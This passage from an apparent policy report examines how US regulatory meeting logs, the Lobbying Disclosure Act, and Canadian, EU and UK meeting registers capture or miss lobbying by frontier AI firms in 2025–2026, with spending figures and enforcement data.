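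Libgober's study of Federal Reserve meetings and share prices comes closer to measuring the benefit. The Federal Reserve published summaries of its meetings during those years, so competitors could have noticed a rival's meeting and asked for their own. Firms that had met officials still gained more than those competitors. The summaries may have been too brief to show competitors what they needed to answer, though Libgober's caution about which firms ask for meetings applies here too.

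In a 2019 article, Pamela Ban and Hye Young You listed more than 2,900 organizations that had lobbied on Dodd–Frank in Congress, at the SEC or both, and checked which ones the SEC cited in its final rules. Organizations that had met with the SEC were much more likely to be cited, as were those that had hired its former employees. Citations are a useful measure of influence because the commission writes them itself and has to explain its decisions in the same document. They can also overstate influence, since an agency can cite a company in order to reject its argument. Large organizations with good lawyers tend to have both meetings and comments worth citing, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the meetings from that of the comments.

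None of the three studies compares an agency before and after it began publishing its meetings. They show that access was unequal and that firms with access did well while the logs were public. To measure the effect of publication, a researcher would need meeting records from before 2010 that the agencies did not publish at the time. Internal calendars, which people can sometimes get under FOIA, might supply them.

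### Independent agencies after February 2025

For decades OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended review to these agencies in February 2025, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explained how they should comply with the 1993 order. The 2025 order covered the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks but not its decisions on interest rates.

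In principle, this extends disclosure. OIRA's duties apply to any regulation it is reviewing, so a company that lobbies OIRA about an SEC rule should now appear in OIRA's log. If the Federal Communications Commission proposed a reporting standard for AI models and OIRA reviewed it, a frontier AI firm could appear in both agencies' records. The commission's file would have to include a summary of the firm's arguments, while OIRA's log would list the meeting and any handouts.

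But the same order gave companies more reason to lobby White House staff outside OIRA, whose conversations with companies don't go in the log.

### The AI diffusion rule

The clearest test of the log in frontier AI policy is a rule from the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" to limit how many advanced AI chips other countries could buy and to control exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The 1993 order generally exempts foreign affairs rules from OIRA's review, but not rules on exporting non-defense goods, so OIRA had to review this one.

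Anyone can search the log using the rule's number, 0694-AJ90, which appears in the notice for a public briefing by BIS (2025). Published accounts of the dispute over the rule don't establish whether anyone met OIRA about it, but they do show that some companies had found other ways to get information about its contents. On January 5, 2025, Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, attacked the rule in a blog post as among the "most destructive" ever to hit the US technology industry. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Glueck had evidently read a near-final draft. OIRA doesn't give its visitors drafts, so someone else must have supplied it.

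Trade associations complained to President Biden, in a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), that they had learned of the plans only in December and that officials had consulted neither industry nor academics. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect without an earlier proposal. Meetings at OIRA were therefore the only formal chance to object before publication, and only for those who knew the rule was there. The associations' complaint is consistent with Oracle's draft if the text had leaked to a few companies.

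The chipmaker Nvidia took its objections directly to Trump when he was president-elect. OIRA's log couldn't have covered that contact, because a president-elect is not part of the office's review.

The new administration abandoned the rule in May. OIRA received a notice to rescind it on May 7, according to *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows the office's announcements. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By then the notice had been at OIRA for six days. Companies had had almost four months before that to press the new administration, and no rule required anyone to log those conversations.

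The formal repeal took much longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that Commerce sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, but could not explain why. OIRA has to release its review documents once an agency announces that it won't publish a rule, but an agency that withdraws a draft can say that it is still working on it. Outsiders may therefore wait a long time to learn whether a company's objection contributed to the withdrawal.

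### Decisions that never reach the log

Two of the Commerce Department's 2026 chip rules originated outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued them. In January, BIS allowed case-by-case approval for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, a policy Trump had announced on December 8, 2025. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed a November rule on remote access to advanced chips. If OIRA reviewed these rules, its log would cover any meetings it held about them, but not a chipmaker's conversation with the president before December 8 or with the National Security Council while its staff were drafting the November rule.

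Most of the government's dealings with frontier AI firms in 2026 didn't produce a regulation, which Executive Order 12866 defines as an agency statement of general applicability that the agency intends to have the force of law. The president, who signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security, is not an agency. The June directive to Anthropic was binding but applied to a single company. The voluntary framework applies to several companies, but officials describe it as voluntary, so it isn't meant to have the force of law.

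Officials therefore had no duty under the 1993 order to send OIRA any of these documents, and OIRA doesn't hold logged meetings on documents it isn't reviewing. The log has no entries about the 90-day review period in the May draft or the exclusion of open models in August.

The definition depends on what the agency intends, which gives officials a lot of discretion. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the new process could shape how companies develop and use advanced AI. A nonprofit watchdog called the process a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If companies feel unable to refuse the review, the framework has much of the effect of a regulation.

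Treating the document as a significant regulatory action would have made only part of the negotiation public. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, officials would have had to send a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), and after publication the public could have compared that draft with the final text. OIRA would also have had to log any marked-up copy it received directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But the firms sent their comments to the administration while officials were still writing, and the order doesn't require agencies to log what companies send them at that stage. The Dodd–Frank regulators published logs of their early meetings even though no law required it.

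## Lobbying reports by AI firms and what they leave out

OIRA's log covers only regulations, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) covers contacts about almost anything the executive branch does. Its text on GovInfo lists executive orders, programs, policies, contracts and licenses as subjects of lobbying. The LDA therefore applies to a frontier AI firm that lobbies the White House about the voluntary framework, even though officials never sent the framework to OIRA. Congress's stated aims were public awareness and confidence in government, and the LDA does not limit whom lobbyists may meet or what they may ask for.

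### Who has to register

A lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client over three months on lobbying. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official on the client's behalf. Preparation, research and coordination with other lobbyists also count toward the 20 percent.

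For someone who works 40 hours a week, or 520 hours a quarter, the 20 percent threshold for being a lobbyist is 104 hours. A policy director who spends 90 hours in a quarter preparing for and holding talks with White House aides is therefore not a lobbyist, but would be at 110 hours.

A company with at least one lobbyist on staff must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years. Inside Political Law (2025), a law firm's blog, called the spending thresholds low and the threshold for being a lobbyist relatively high.

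The test for who counts as a lobbyist can exclude everyone on a team. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of two lawyers who work for the same client. One spends 15 percent of that work time on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25 percent but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns.

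### Which officials count

The covered executive officials are the president, the vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees down to about the rank of assistant secretary, generals and admirals, and lower-ranking political appointees in confidential or policy jobs. Career civil servants, even senior managers, generally aren't covered.

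The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, are both in the Executive Office of the President, so all their staff count as covered officials. The director of the National Security Agency, normally a general or admiral, also counts. Most of the agency's civilian experts don't, although a firm may talk to them far more often about how the government tests its models.

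A company can shorten this list by choosing to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying. That definition covers everyone in the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work, but only the two most senior officials in each of the Executive Office's other units. It also covers cabinet members and their immediate deputies. A company that uses it could lobby a mid-level aide to the cyber director all quarter without reporting the contact. But the company must also include the cost of lobbying state governments and of appeals to the public, so its reported spending may be higher.

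### What a chief executive's call leaves behind

Trump is a covered official and executive orders are a covered subject, so a chief executive who calls him to object to an order makes a lobbying contact. But few chief executives spend a fifth of their time on lobbying, as the legal definition of a lobbyist requires. In an example from the House guidance, the head of a defense contractor flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a Pentagon official. The company has decided that the executive is not a lobbyist, so it reports only the cost of the trip, including a share of the executive's salary.

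A phone call costs much less. If a chief executive earns $2 million a year for 2,000 hours of work, half an hour on the phone costs the company $500. Companies round their quarterly total to the nearest $10,000, so the call will usually not change the figure.

Companies' lobbying reports list only the issues their lobbyists worked on and the agencies those lobbyists contacted, so a call to the president from a chief executive who isn't a lobbyist adds nothing to either list. If no lobbyist at the company worked on an executive order or contacted the White House that quarter, the report would mention neither the order nor the White House. Any call that Musk or Zuckerberg made to Trump before May 21, when he postponed signing the order, could have gone unreported in this way.

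### The exceptions

The LDA has 19 exceptions to the definition of a lobbying contact. Several of them could cover messages between a frontier AI firm and the government:

- written answers to an official's request for specific information
- messages that a law, an agency or a federal contract or license requires
- messages that a firm could not report without revealing information the law protects, such as classified material
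- messages to an agency about a law enforcement inquiry or a proceeding that it must by law keep confidential
- taking part in a committee covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most of these exceptions are reasonable on their own. It would make little sense to treat a company as lobbying when it answers a subpoena. However, the exception for written answers could cover much of the 2026 negotiations. If officials sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a draft of the framework with questions about particular terms, the firms could argue that their written replies were not lobbying contacts. The argument would be weaker if a firm returned a marked-up copy proposing changes that officials had not asked about.

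The exceptions hide a contact's existence more than its expense. Under the House guidance, an excepted message that supports other lobbying contacts still counts as lobbying activity, so the company has to include its cost, and the time spent on it counts toward the 20 percent threshold.

### Anthropic's report for April to June 2026

A registered company files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers the signing of Executive Order 14409 and the full duration of the June directive against its models.

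The figures and topics below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and, for the exact total, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The form does not require the details in the last column.

| Line of the form | What Anthropic reported | What the form does not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $1.97 million | How much went to each issue or agency |
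| Specific issues | Export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among others | What Anthropic wanted on any of them |
| Congress and agencies contacted | Both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, among others | Which officials, on what dates, and who asked for the contact |
| Lobbyists | Its own employees who met the test | Other staff who talked to officials |

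The first line is a good-faith estimate. It includes fees to outside lobbying firms, which also file reports of their own.

The issues line is the most informative part of a lobbying report because the LDA requires more than a general category. Under the House guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, and readers should be able to understand the specific issue from the report itself. But a company can meet this standard without stating its position. "Export controls" could cover Anthropic's long-standing support for limits on chip sales to China, its objections to the June directive against its own models, or both. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI labs lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter. A lab doing so might want permission to cooperate with competitors on safety, or government action against a larger company.

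The agencies line in Anthropic's lobbying report confirms that its lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department and the White House. It doesn't show whether they did so before or after the June 12 directive, or whether officials asked for the commitments that Anthropic announced on June 30. Canada's monthly lobbying reports, by contrast, give the date of a meeting and the name of the senior official.

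The list of lobbyists probably leaves out many of the people who mattered most in June. Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington the weekend after the directive. An engineer who then worked on nothing else until the government lifted the controls on June 30 would have spent 12 eight-hour working days on it, or 96 hours, which is below the 104-hour threshold for being listed.

Anthropic's lobbying report was due on July 20, nearly seven weeks after Trump signed the order and 12 days before officials had to finish the voluntary framework. A rival could have learned from the report that Anthropic was lobbying the White House, but not what the company had proposed. The report covering July's negotiations was not due until October.

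### What the firms spent

| Firm | 2025 (millions of dollars) | April to June 2026 (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 13.2 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 9 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | under 3.5 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | about 3 | 1.20 |

The 2025 totals for Meta and Google are the sums of four quarterly figures. Axios (2025) reported the first quarter, when Meta spent $8 million while fighting an antitrust case, and Axios (2025) reported the second. The other two come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The Microsoft and OpenAI totals are estimates based partly on half-year comparisons in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times figures.

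Specialist AI labs spend less on lobbying than older technology companies, but their spending is growing much faster. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled over the same period, to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

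Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter, even though the law requires firms to report it. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year before.

Compilers of these figures get different totals for the same quarter. POGO's comparison with the second quarter implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million then, but The Next Web's figures add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some money twice because a company's total should already include what it paid those firms.

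Totals for lobbying on AI are even rougher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. But each lobbying report gives one sum for all the issues it lists, so the reports don't show how much of a broad contract went to AI.

Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. That was 17 more than Fortune (2026) reported for the same companies in the first quarter.

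### Audits and penalties

Congress requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to check compliance every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO randomly sampled 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports, interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support their filings.

Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports. About half the reports listed a federal agency as contacted, and lobbyists could document all the listed agencies for 81 percent of those reports, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. A missing document doesn't prove that a report is wrong, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't require lobbyists to keep records.

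The most common problem was the disclosure of former government jobs. Lobbyists must disclose senior government and congressional staff positions they have held in the past 20 years, but an estimated 22 percent of reports may not have done so properly. GAO also compared 160 reports of political contributions with federal election data and estimated that 7 percent left out at least one contribution.

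When lobbyists don't file a required report and ignore a warning from Congress for 60 days, Congress refers them to the US attorney's office in Washington. The office received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 through 2025, and by December 2025 the lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases. Many of the remaining cases involve people who no longer work for the lobbying firm, so the unresolved share overstates deliberate evasion.

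The maximum penalties are a fine of $200,000 per violation and five years in prison, but the office did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal enforcement action in 2025. Officials said they had enough resources, with one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals. Enforcement mostly consists of emails, letters and phone calls, which often get missing forms filed but do little to deter companies from leaving information out of the forms they file.

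GAO checks only registered lobbyists. It does not look for people who should have registered but didn't, or check whether a report covers all of a company's lobbying. Its finding that most lobbyists demonstrated compliance therefore does not rule out a large amount of unreported lobbying.

### Unregistered lobbying

For a 2014 article, *Just How Many Newt Gingrich's Are There on K Street?*, Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas took a sample of people who worked in Washington lobbying and policy advocacy and checked how many had registered as lobbyists. About half had not. The title refers to Gingrich, now a leader of Project Meridian, because he worked as a highly paid consultant after leaving Congress but did not register.

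Many of those people may not have broken the law, since they could have stayed under the 20 percent threshold or avoided direct contact with officials. The study is better evidence of how much the definition leaves out than of how many lobbyists break the law. It fits d'Este and colleagues' finding that lobbying firms earned more after hiring former congressional officials who didn't register.

Kevin Wei and colleagues examined a wider set of channels of influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about and how they frame them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control of information.

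The interviews took place before the negotiations of 2026, and they record what experts believed, not whether any channel changed a decision. But they suggest that even a perfect lobbying report would miss much of how AI firms influence policy. A company that shapes an official's view of which risks matter, through research or informal conversations, may never need to lobby on a particular text. More recent counts by POGO and Issue One show how quickly the firms' lobbying has grown, but they rely on the same reports and so have the same gaps.

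### What companies pay lobbyists for

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi used years of federal lobbying reports to test whether companies pay lobbyists for expertise or for connections. They inferred lobbyists' connections from their campaign donations to members of Congress. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on that committee's subjects, which is hard to explain if they were valued mainly for their knowledge of the old subjects. The study also found some experts whom politicians of both parties seemed to consult, but lobbyists earned extra money more consistently for connections than for expertise.

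A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen supports the view that clients pay lobbyists for their connections. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, although they presumably knew as much about policy as before.

Both studies concern Congress, and a White House run by a small group of aides might work differently. Connections probably matter more there, because fewer people make the decisions. If so, the official's name would be one of the most useful facts to disclose about a private contact, but the LDA does not require it. The closest substitute in the reports is the lobbyist's former jobs, and GAO finds more errors in that item than in any other.

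### Whether stricter disclosure changes anything

Researchers have compared the fifty states' lobbying laws to see whether stricter ones matter, with mixed results. In the 1990s some economists argued that strict rules keep smaller groups out of lobbying. David Lowery and Virginia Gray tested that idea in a 1997 article, *How Some Rules Just Don't Matter*, and found little sign that stricter rules affected how many organizations lobbied.

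Patrick Flavin's *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015) is more encouraging for supporters of disclosure. It found that policy reflected the opinions of rich and poor citizens more equally in states with stricter lobbying laws. However, states that choose strict lobbying laws may differ in other ways that make their politics more equal. The standard measures of strictness also combine reporting duties with bans on gifts and other conduct, so the pattern can't show that disclosure made the difference.

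Following states as their laws change would be better, but legislatures often tighten lobbying rules after a scandal, and the scandal itself may make officials more careful for a while. James Strickland's 2019 article on the states, *A Paradox of Political Reform*, also raised the possibility that tougher rules drive some interests off the public register. If so, a fall in registered lobbying after a reform could mean that there was less lobbying or only that less of it was visible.

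The same doubt applies to the federal change in 2007, when Congress made reports quarterly and shortened the period for the 20 percent test from six months to three. The number of registered lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 to about 12,000 by 2013. The Center for Responsive Politics, a research group, found that 46 percent of the people who had lobbied in 2011 but dropped off the register in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some may have changed duties, and President Obama's limits on hiring lobbyists gave others a reason to deregister, but many probably kept doing similar work without reporting it.

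The causal evidence on American lobbying disclosure is thin. The best evidence that disclosure has an effect is that the share prices of the heaviest lobbying spenders fell around the time of the 2007 law, but disclosure was only one part of that law. No published study appears to have isolated a change in disclosure rules and shown that it altered the text of a policy.

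## Meeting registers in Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom

US lobbying reports name the agencies a company contacted but not the officials. Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom publish lists that name the minister or senior official, usually with the date. In Canada the lobbyist files the report, while in the EU and the UK the government publishes records of its own officials' meetings.

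| | Canada | European Commission | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company or its hired lobbyist | The Commission | The minister's department |
| Officials covered | Ministers, their staff, legislators, and officials down to assistant deputy minister | Commissioners, their staff, and managers down to head of unit | Ministers and the most senior officials, but not political advisers |
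| What the public sees | Date, official, general subject | Organization, subject, minutes | Date, organization, purpose in a few words |
| When | By the 15th of the next month | Within two weeks | About three months after the quarter ends |
| Penalty | Fines and prison, rarely used | No meeting without registration | None in law for a missing entry |

### Canada's eight-hour threshold

Canada's Lobbying Act requires a company to register its lobbyists, the departments they approach and the subjects they raise. The company must also report each conversation it has arranged with a senior official within 15 days after the end of the month.

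In Canada, outside consultants must register for every client. A company that uses its own employees has to register only when lobbying is a "significant part" of their combined duties. Commissioners of lobbying used to read this as 32 hours in four weeks, a figure they borrowed from American law. On January 19, 2026, the current commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, cut it to eight hours, including preparation. Two employees who each spend half a day preparing for and attending a meeting would now reach the threshold. Bélanger told a parliamentary committee that the threshold should be zero, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

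Registrations rose after Canada changed its requirements, which suggests that the earlier definition left some lobbying unregistered. By May 5, 211 new organizations and companies had joined the registry, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *2025-26 Annual Report* (2026). The number of companies registering their own employees in January was more than double the five-year monthly average, according to *Corporate employee lobbying up more than 70% after changes to registration requirements* (Penrose, 2026).

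Some of the growth in Canadian lobbying has causes other than the threshold change. Reports of individual conversations reached a record 6,093 in October 2025, three months before the change, and the trade dispute with the United States probably gave companies more to discuss. But hundreds of new registrants are unlikely to have all started lobbying in the same few months, so the old threshold had probably kept a lot of lobbying off the register.

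### What the registry shows about AI firms

Companies and other groups reported 39,879 conversations in the year to March 2026, including 2,843 with ministers. Lobbied Canada, an unofficial site that appears to use the registry's data, listed 127 conversations with Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, in about the year to summer 2026. One was with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, on April 17. The entry lists Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez.

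Cohere's report on that conversation was due by May 15, four weeks later, so a competitor could have learned of it much sooner than under the UK's rules. But Gomez may not have taken part. According to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports* page, the registry names a company's most senior paid officer on every report, whether or not that person took part. Readers can therefore be fairly sure which official a company met, but not who represented the company.

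A separate Lobbied Canada page counted 144 contacts by Cohere over the year. The registered subjects are more informative than the count. They included advice to Canada's AI safety institute, changes to government purchasing policy, and a federal investment in Cohere through the national strategy for AI computing. The Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the company had received nearly $250 million from the federal government and had spent about $1 million since 2023 on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and the UK. The registry let outsiders connect the company's request with the money it received, although ministers might have funded the country's leading model developer without any lobbying.

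Talks about contracts are easier to keep private because a company's own employees do not have to register when they lobby for a government contract, although consultants do. Cohere has signed an agreement to help the Canadian government use AI across its departments, and Cohere's staff could have discussed contracts under that agreement without reporting the conversations.

In June 2025 the Investigative Journalism Foundation found that Google Canada and Cohere had reported meeting Solomon in his first month as minister. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said in October that the company's executives had also been meeting Solomon (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI hints at opening Canadian office amid talks on sovereign AI*). OpenAI was then promoting its "OpenAI for Countries" program, while Canada was deciding how to spend $2 billion on AI computing.

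OpenAI's most consequential contacts with Canadian officials followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Before the shooting, the company had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, which included talk of gun violence, but had not told the police. The opinion essay *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) adds that an OpenAI representative met the provincial government after the shooting and did not mention the flagged conversations. Even a complete list of meetings would have shown only that this meeting took place, not what was left out of it.

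Solomon then called OpenAI to a meeting. In a letter of February 26, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, thanked him for convening it. Companies don't have to report a policy discussion that an official initiated, so this one could have stayed out of the registry. The public learned of it from the news and from OpenAI's letter. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive in March. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported that by April the AI safety institute had access to all of the company's safety protocols. This was a real concession, but OpenAI made it under pressure from a shooting and press reports, not from a disclosure rule.

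### Unreported contacts and unused penalties

Canadian reports also leave out emails, text messages and any conversation that nobody arranged in advance. A witness told the committee in April that they had often talked casually with legislators and policy advisers at airports and conferences (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). British Columbia's lobbying law covers written and unplanned contacts, and Bélanger wants Parliament to copy it. This is one of 21 changes proposed in *Modernizing the Lobbying Act* (Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada, 2026).

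A person can also advise the prime minister without counting as an official. In September 2024 Mark Carney became chair of an economic task force for Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, but Carney formally worked for the Liberal Party and its leader. Bélanger confirmed that companies did not have to report lobbying Carney, who later became prime minister.

Bélanger's office checks a 5 percent sample of the reports it receives by asking the officials named in them whether the details are right. In 2025-26 officials confirmed 1,545 reports and corrected 191, so about one in nine of those checked contained an error. The checks give the office a second account of each sampled conversation, which US auditors lack, but they can't reveal a conversation that the company never reported.

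Canada's maximum penalty under *An Act respecting lobbying* is a fine of $200,000 and two years in prison. Bélanger can't impose it or publicly declare that someone broke the act. She has to refer suspected offenses to the national police. In nearly nine years she has referred 19 cases, which have led to two charges. In 2025-26 the police returned three files without charging anyone. In an earlier case, a court fined Bruce Carson, a former aide to Prime Minister Stephen Harper, $50,000 in 2016 for illegal lobbying.

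Democracy Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, accuses Bélanger and the police of hiding 13 violations and wants a penalty for each. The Government Relations Institute of Canada, which represents lobbyists, told the committee that Canada's system is already among the most rigorous in the world and that Parliament should change it only if there is clear evidence of a problem (House of Commons of Canada). The institute is probably right about the comparison, but the rarity of charges is evidence of a problem. An earlier parliamentary review, in 2012, heard 30 witnesses and made 11 recommendations, none of which led to a change (Cresswell, 2026, *ETHI's 2012 Lobbying Act review*).

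### The European Commission: no registration, no meeting

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Organizations that want to influence it can join the Transparency Register, which lists their interests, clients and lobbying budgets. Since late 2014, commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments have been expected to refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists, though the EU does not fine companies for staying out. The register grew from about 7,000 organizations to more than 11,000 within three years, which is decent evidence that organizations will disclose some information to keep their access.

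Two decisions of December 4, 2024 extended the system. According to the EU Transparency Register (2024), organizations must now register before they can meet any Commission manager down to head of unit, the official in charge of a small policy team. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, says the number of officials who must publish their meetings rose from about 400 to 1,500. The Commission must also publish minutes with the main arguments and conclusions. The *Transparency* page of CINEA, an EU agency that applies the same rules, gives a deadline of two weeks.

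The minutes are the closest foreign equivalent to the notes that lobbyists file at the US Federal Communications Commission. The official writes them, so a company can't leave out an argument it wants to hide, although the official might. The two-week deadline is much longer than the American deadline of two business days.

European Commission policy officers below head of unit don't have to publish their meetings, even though they often draft the text. The rules also exempt submissions that answer an official's specific request for information or expertise, according to the European Commission (2024). This exemption could cover a frontier AI firm's written answer to a question about how to define a powerful model. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants the rules to cover all staff who work on political matters and doubts that the rules will have any effect until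 someone enforces them.

A case from before the extension shows how much the minutes could matter. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents obtained from the Commission through records requests. They included the record of a June 2022 meeting at which OpenAI told officials it was worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI made the same argument in a paper it sent in September 2022. The final law put general-purpose models under separate rules. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, but the documents let outsiders compare OpenAI's request with the law. They became public a year after the meeting, when Parliament had already settled its position on the bill.

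### The AI Act's code of practice and amendments

The new publication rules took effect in January 2025, while outside experts were drafting a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The Commission ran the process and invited about a thousand participants, but the experts who chaired the drafting groups were not Commission managers, so the rules did not require them to publish their contacts with firms.

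In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that the largest model developers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most civil society participants joined large online sessions. The imbalance mattered because a participant in a small workshop can dispute a particular sentence and get an immediate reply, though the firms had a legitimate reason to be there, since the code was for them.

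The same groups later counted about 150 meetings between the technology industry and senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025, with AI a frequent subject. Euronews (2025) reported that only about 16 percent of all the Commission's published meetings in the months after it took office in December 2024 were with nongovernmental organizations. The consumer group BEUC was an exception, with 28 meetings, one fewer than BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation. Transparency International's EU office said that unbalanced access could lead the Commission to serve only a few organizations' interests.

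Both counts measure access, and neither shows whether meetings changed a policy. The later amendments to the AI Act show how hard that would be to test. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies published a letter asking the Commission to pause parts of the law for two years. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. A researcher who compared the companies' private meetings with the proposal would find a close fit, but officials could have taken the idea from the public letter or from governments that also wanted a delay.

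The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission whether and how it checks that officials draw up "meaningful minutes" of meetings with lobbyists. A better-known case concerned text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the chief executive of Pfizer during talks over a vaccine contract. In January 2022 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not properly searched for the messages. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, but in May 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's refusal to give the messages to The New York Times. The court wanted a credible explanation of why the Commission no longer had them, and they have never been made public. Meeting registers don't record exchanges like these, so the public depends on officials keeping their messages.

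### The United Kingdom's quarterly lists

UK departments publish their ministers' meetings with outside organizations every quarter. The Ministerial Code, which the prime minister issues and enforces, requires this, but no law does. A typical entry from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) records that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, met the computing company CoreWeave on October 21, 2025, "to discuss AI infrastructure". The list containing this entry is dated March 24, 2026, five months after the meeting (DSIT, 2026).

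Journalists and campaigners have used these meeting lists to count how often the UK government that took office in July 2024 met technology companies. Their totals differ because they cover different people and companies.

| Who met the companies | Period | Meetings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle, with people close to or representing the technology sector | Six months | 28 | Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* |
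| All ministers, with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | July to December 2024 | 90 | Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* |
| Ministers and senior civil servants, with technology executives and lobbyists | July to December 2024 | 161 | City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* |
| Kyle, with seven US companies including Anthropic and OpenAI | January to March 2025 | 15 | Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) |

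The 15 meetings, which Tech.eu presented as a rise, amount to five a month, close to the rate that Stacey and Milmo had already found. Their comparison of Kyle with his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, is more informative because both ministers held the same office under the same disclosure rule. Kyle met the sector nearly 70 percent more often, though AI had become a larger part of the job by then, which could explain much of the difference. Publishing the meetings had clearly not discouraged Kyle, who defended them as "how you deliver value for the public".

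### The UK's agreements with AI firms

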